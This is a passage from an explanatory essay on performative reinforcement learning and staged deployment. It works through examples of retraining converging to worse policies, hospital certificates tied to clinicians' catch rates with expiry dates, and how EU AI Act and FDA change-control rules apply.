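The one-state example with actions $a$ and $b$ shows how retraining can make things worse. With $k = 0.2$, the best policy plays $a$ a quarter of the time and earns 0.525. While this policy is in use, $a$ yields 0.45 and $b$ yields 0.55, so always playing $b$ looks better in the data. A developer who retrains on those data switches to always playing $b$, and the reward drops to 0.5. Both actions now yield 0.5, so the developer sees no reason to change again, and the new policy is stable but worse than the one it replaced.

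Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the developer adds a large enough penalty, which favours policies that spread their visits evenly over states and actions. The weight $w$ on the penalty must satisfy

$$w > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2k_r + 5S k_P)}{(1-\gamma)^4} ,$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $k_r$ and $k_P$ are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transition probabilities. Take ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the transitions do not respond at all and the rewards respond very weakly, with $k_r = 0.01$. The weight must then exceed about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy's return is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 190,000 for every policy. The rewards would hardly affect which policy the developer ends up with. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, since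 the condition is sufficient and not necessary, but then the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Retraining a model within a pilot, on people who have already reacted to it, also increases its possible error outside the pilot. In the bounds that Rodemann and colleagues prove, this error grows with each round of retraining, and it grows exponentially if the response is strong. They recommend keeping the model trained before anyone reacted and using the later data only to estimate how many people respond.

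### Slow environments and the search for the best policy

The original theory assumes that the environment adjusts fully as soon as a policy is in use. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) instead models each round's environment as depending on both the current policy and the previous round's environment. If the organisation keeps one policy in place, the environment gradually approaches a limit.

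Staged release is riskier when the environment responds gradually. Suppose the response closes a tenth of the remaining distance to its final level each week. After four weeks, 0.9⁴ or 66% of the distance is left, so only about a third of the response has appeared. For the lender with a loss limit of 0.05, suppose the true sensitivity is exactly 0.2, as the guard assumes. After the first step of 0.1, the loss will eventually rise from 0.02 to 0.04, at which point the rule allows no further step. But a lender that measures after four weeks finds a loss of only about 0.027 and takes another step of about 0.065. The guard was large enough, but because the lender moved too soon, the loss exceeds the limit, reaching about 0.053 once applicants have fully adjusted to both steps.

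Rank and colleagues compare three ways of retraining in such an environment: retraining every round, retraining after several rounds on data from only the last one, and retraining after several rounds on data from all of them. Their theory suggests that waiting reduces the number of retrainings, and that pooling the data reduces the number of samples needed from each round when the environment changes slowly. In their simulations, the pooled method converged fastest and found the best solutions. All three methods are designed to find a stable policy, so none of them avoids the problem with actions $a$ and $b$.

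*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives the first method proven to find the optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The algorithm makes small random changes to the current policy, tries each altered policy in the environment it creates, and moves in the direction that raises the return. In the one-state example, these trials would show that playing $b$ slightly more than three quarters of the time lowers the average reward. The retraining developer never tests this.

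The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough. It also assumes a penalty large enough to outweigh the response, so the policy the method finds is optimal for the penalised return. The number of trials grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many. Trials are easy to run in a simulator, but in a hospital each one would mean deploying a policy that nobody had shown to be safe, for long enough that clinicians got used to it. The method can therefore find a good policy for someone who already has a faithful simulation of the response or can run a great many experiments on people.

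### A conditional certificate

The hospital can combine these ideas in a certificate that expires. For example, the hospital could certify with 95% confidence that advice from this version of the policy harms at most 0.5% of patients on the named wards, provided that at most 2% of the advice is wrong and clinicians catch at least 75% of the wrong advice. Independent reviewers would measure both rates. The certificate would expire on a given date unless a new review supported it, and if either condition failed, the wards would return to the old tool within two days.

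The certificate's conditions state the assumption about clinicians openly, so someone can test it. Naming the version and the wards prevents the hospital from applying the certificate to a retrained policy or a different mix of patients. Without an expiry date, a certificate based on one good review would stay in force however much people changed afterwards.

The hospital can calculate the expiry date by assuming a limit on how fast clinicians change. Suppose it treats 500 patients a day, so a review of 5,000 recommendations covers ten working days, and the lower confidence bound on the catch rate is again 84%, from 90 catches in 100. If the catch rate can fall by at most 0.3 percentage points a day, it will take at least 30 working days to fall from 84% to 75%. The review measures an average over its ten days, so the 30 days start roughly at the middle of the review, and the certificate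 should expire 25 working days after the review ends. The next review has to start within 15 working days of the end of the first to collect ten days of cases in time, and earlier if the reviewers need time to read them.

With an expiry date, the hospital only has to assume a limit on how far clinicians can change in a few weeks, rather than on how far they will ever change. That assumption is much easier to defend, but it can still fail. For example, a popular consultant might tell colleagues that the tool is never wrong, and the catch rate could collapse in an afternoon. The hospital should therefore also end the certificate early after events such as a software update, a staffing crisis or a burst of complaints.

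Repeated reviews also increase the chance of a mistake. If each of 12 reviews has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a policy that has become unsafe, the chance of at least one such mistake can reach 46%. Li and colleagues handle the same problem by dividing the permitted error among the largest number of rounds their procedure could need. If the hospital does this for 12 reviews, the lower bound from 90 catches in 100 falls from 84% to just under 80%. The certificate would then last only about ten working days beyond the end of the review, so the hospital would have to check more cases each time.

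The hospital needs to test switching back to the old tool before relying on that option, which it could do by returning one ward to the old tool for a day. It also has to keep the old tool running, with staff who know how to use it, and name a person with the authority to make the switch. Delay harms patients. At a harm rate of 0.8%, a ten-day review followed by a two-day switch means 18 more harmed patients than the limit permits.

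### Responses that survive withdrawal

Returning to the old tool restores the old policy, $\beta$, but it may not restore $M(\beta)$. Suppose the old tool gave wrong advice in 3% of cases and clinicians caught 90% of those errors, so the harm rate was 0.3%. After a year with $\pi$, they are out of practice and catch only 70% of the old tool's errors. The harm rate after switching back is 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.9%, which is worse than the 0.8% that prompted the switch. The hospital might do better to keep $\pi$ and pay for extra checking while its clinicians regain their skills.

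There is little evidence on whether such losses last, although the Norwegian colonoscopy study found no clear loss once the tool was gone. Other changes are harder to undo. A hospital may have let go of the staff who used to do the work by hand. If a recommender has changed people's preferences, they may keep the new preferences after the company removes it, and may want the recommender back.

The theory of gradual change does not cover permanent effects. Rank and colleagues assume that an environment under a given policy approaches the same limit wherever it starts, so bringing back the old policy eventually brings back the old environment. If a clinician never regains a lost skill, the environment approaches a different limit after the new policy is withdrawn.

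A conditional certificate should therefore also cover what happens without the policy. The hospital could test clinicians on unaided cases at regular intervals and stop the release if their results fell below a set level. Regular days without the tool might help them stay in practice, but the Polish colonoscopy centres had such days and detection still fell. When a response is severe and permanent, staged release does little more than limit the number of people exposed, because the harm has already happened by the time it can be measured.

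### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains parts of such a scheme. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any that remain. This would apply to a lender whose model keeps retraining on loans it helped approve, but not to the hospital's policy, which stays fixed while the clinicians change.

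Article 72 covers more of the problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after release, and to collect and analyse data on their performance for as long as they are in use. A provider could include the clinicians' catch rate in that plan. But the article does not require providers to measure how people's behaviour changes, and a provider that tracked only the accuracy of the system's advice would see a steady 2% error rate while harm quadrupled. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, but they could be aware of that tendency without measuring the catch rate.

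The Act also requires certificates that outside bodies issue for high-risk systems to expire within four or five years, depending on the type of system. That limit may suit a product whose environment changes slowly, but it is far longer than the few weeks that the hospital's figures would support.

These duties do not yet bind most providers. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date would probably apply to the hospital's tool if it counts as a medical device.

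The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make to its software, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks the changes bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A maker could in principle use such a plan to loosen a threshold in steps, with the permitted range and the test for each step agreed beforehand.

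Such a plan governs changes to the device, so its tests do not apply when clinicians come to trust an unchanged tool and stop checking it. A maker could still write the clinicians' response into the protocol, for example by making each new threshold depend on the catch rate measured at hospitals already using the previous one. Those hospitals would have to agree to collect that figure, which few now record.
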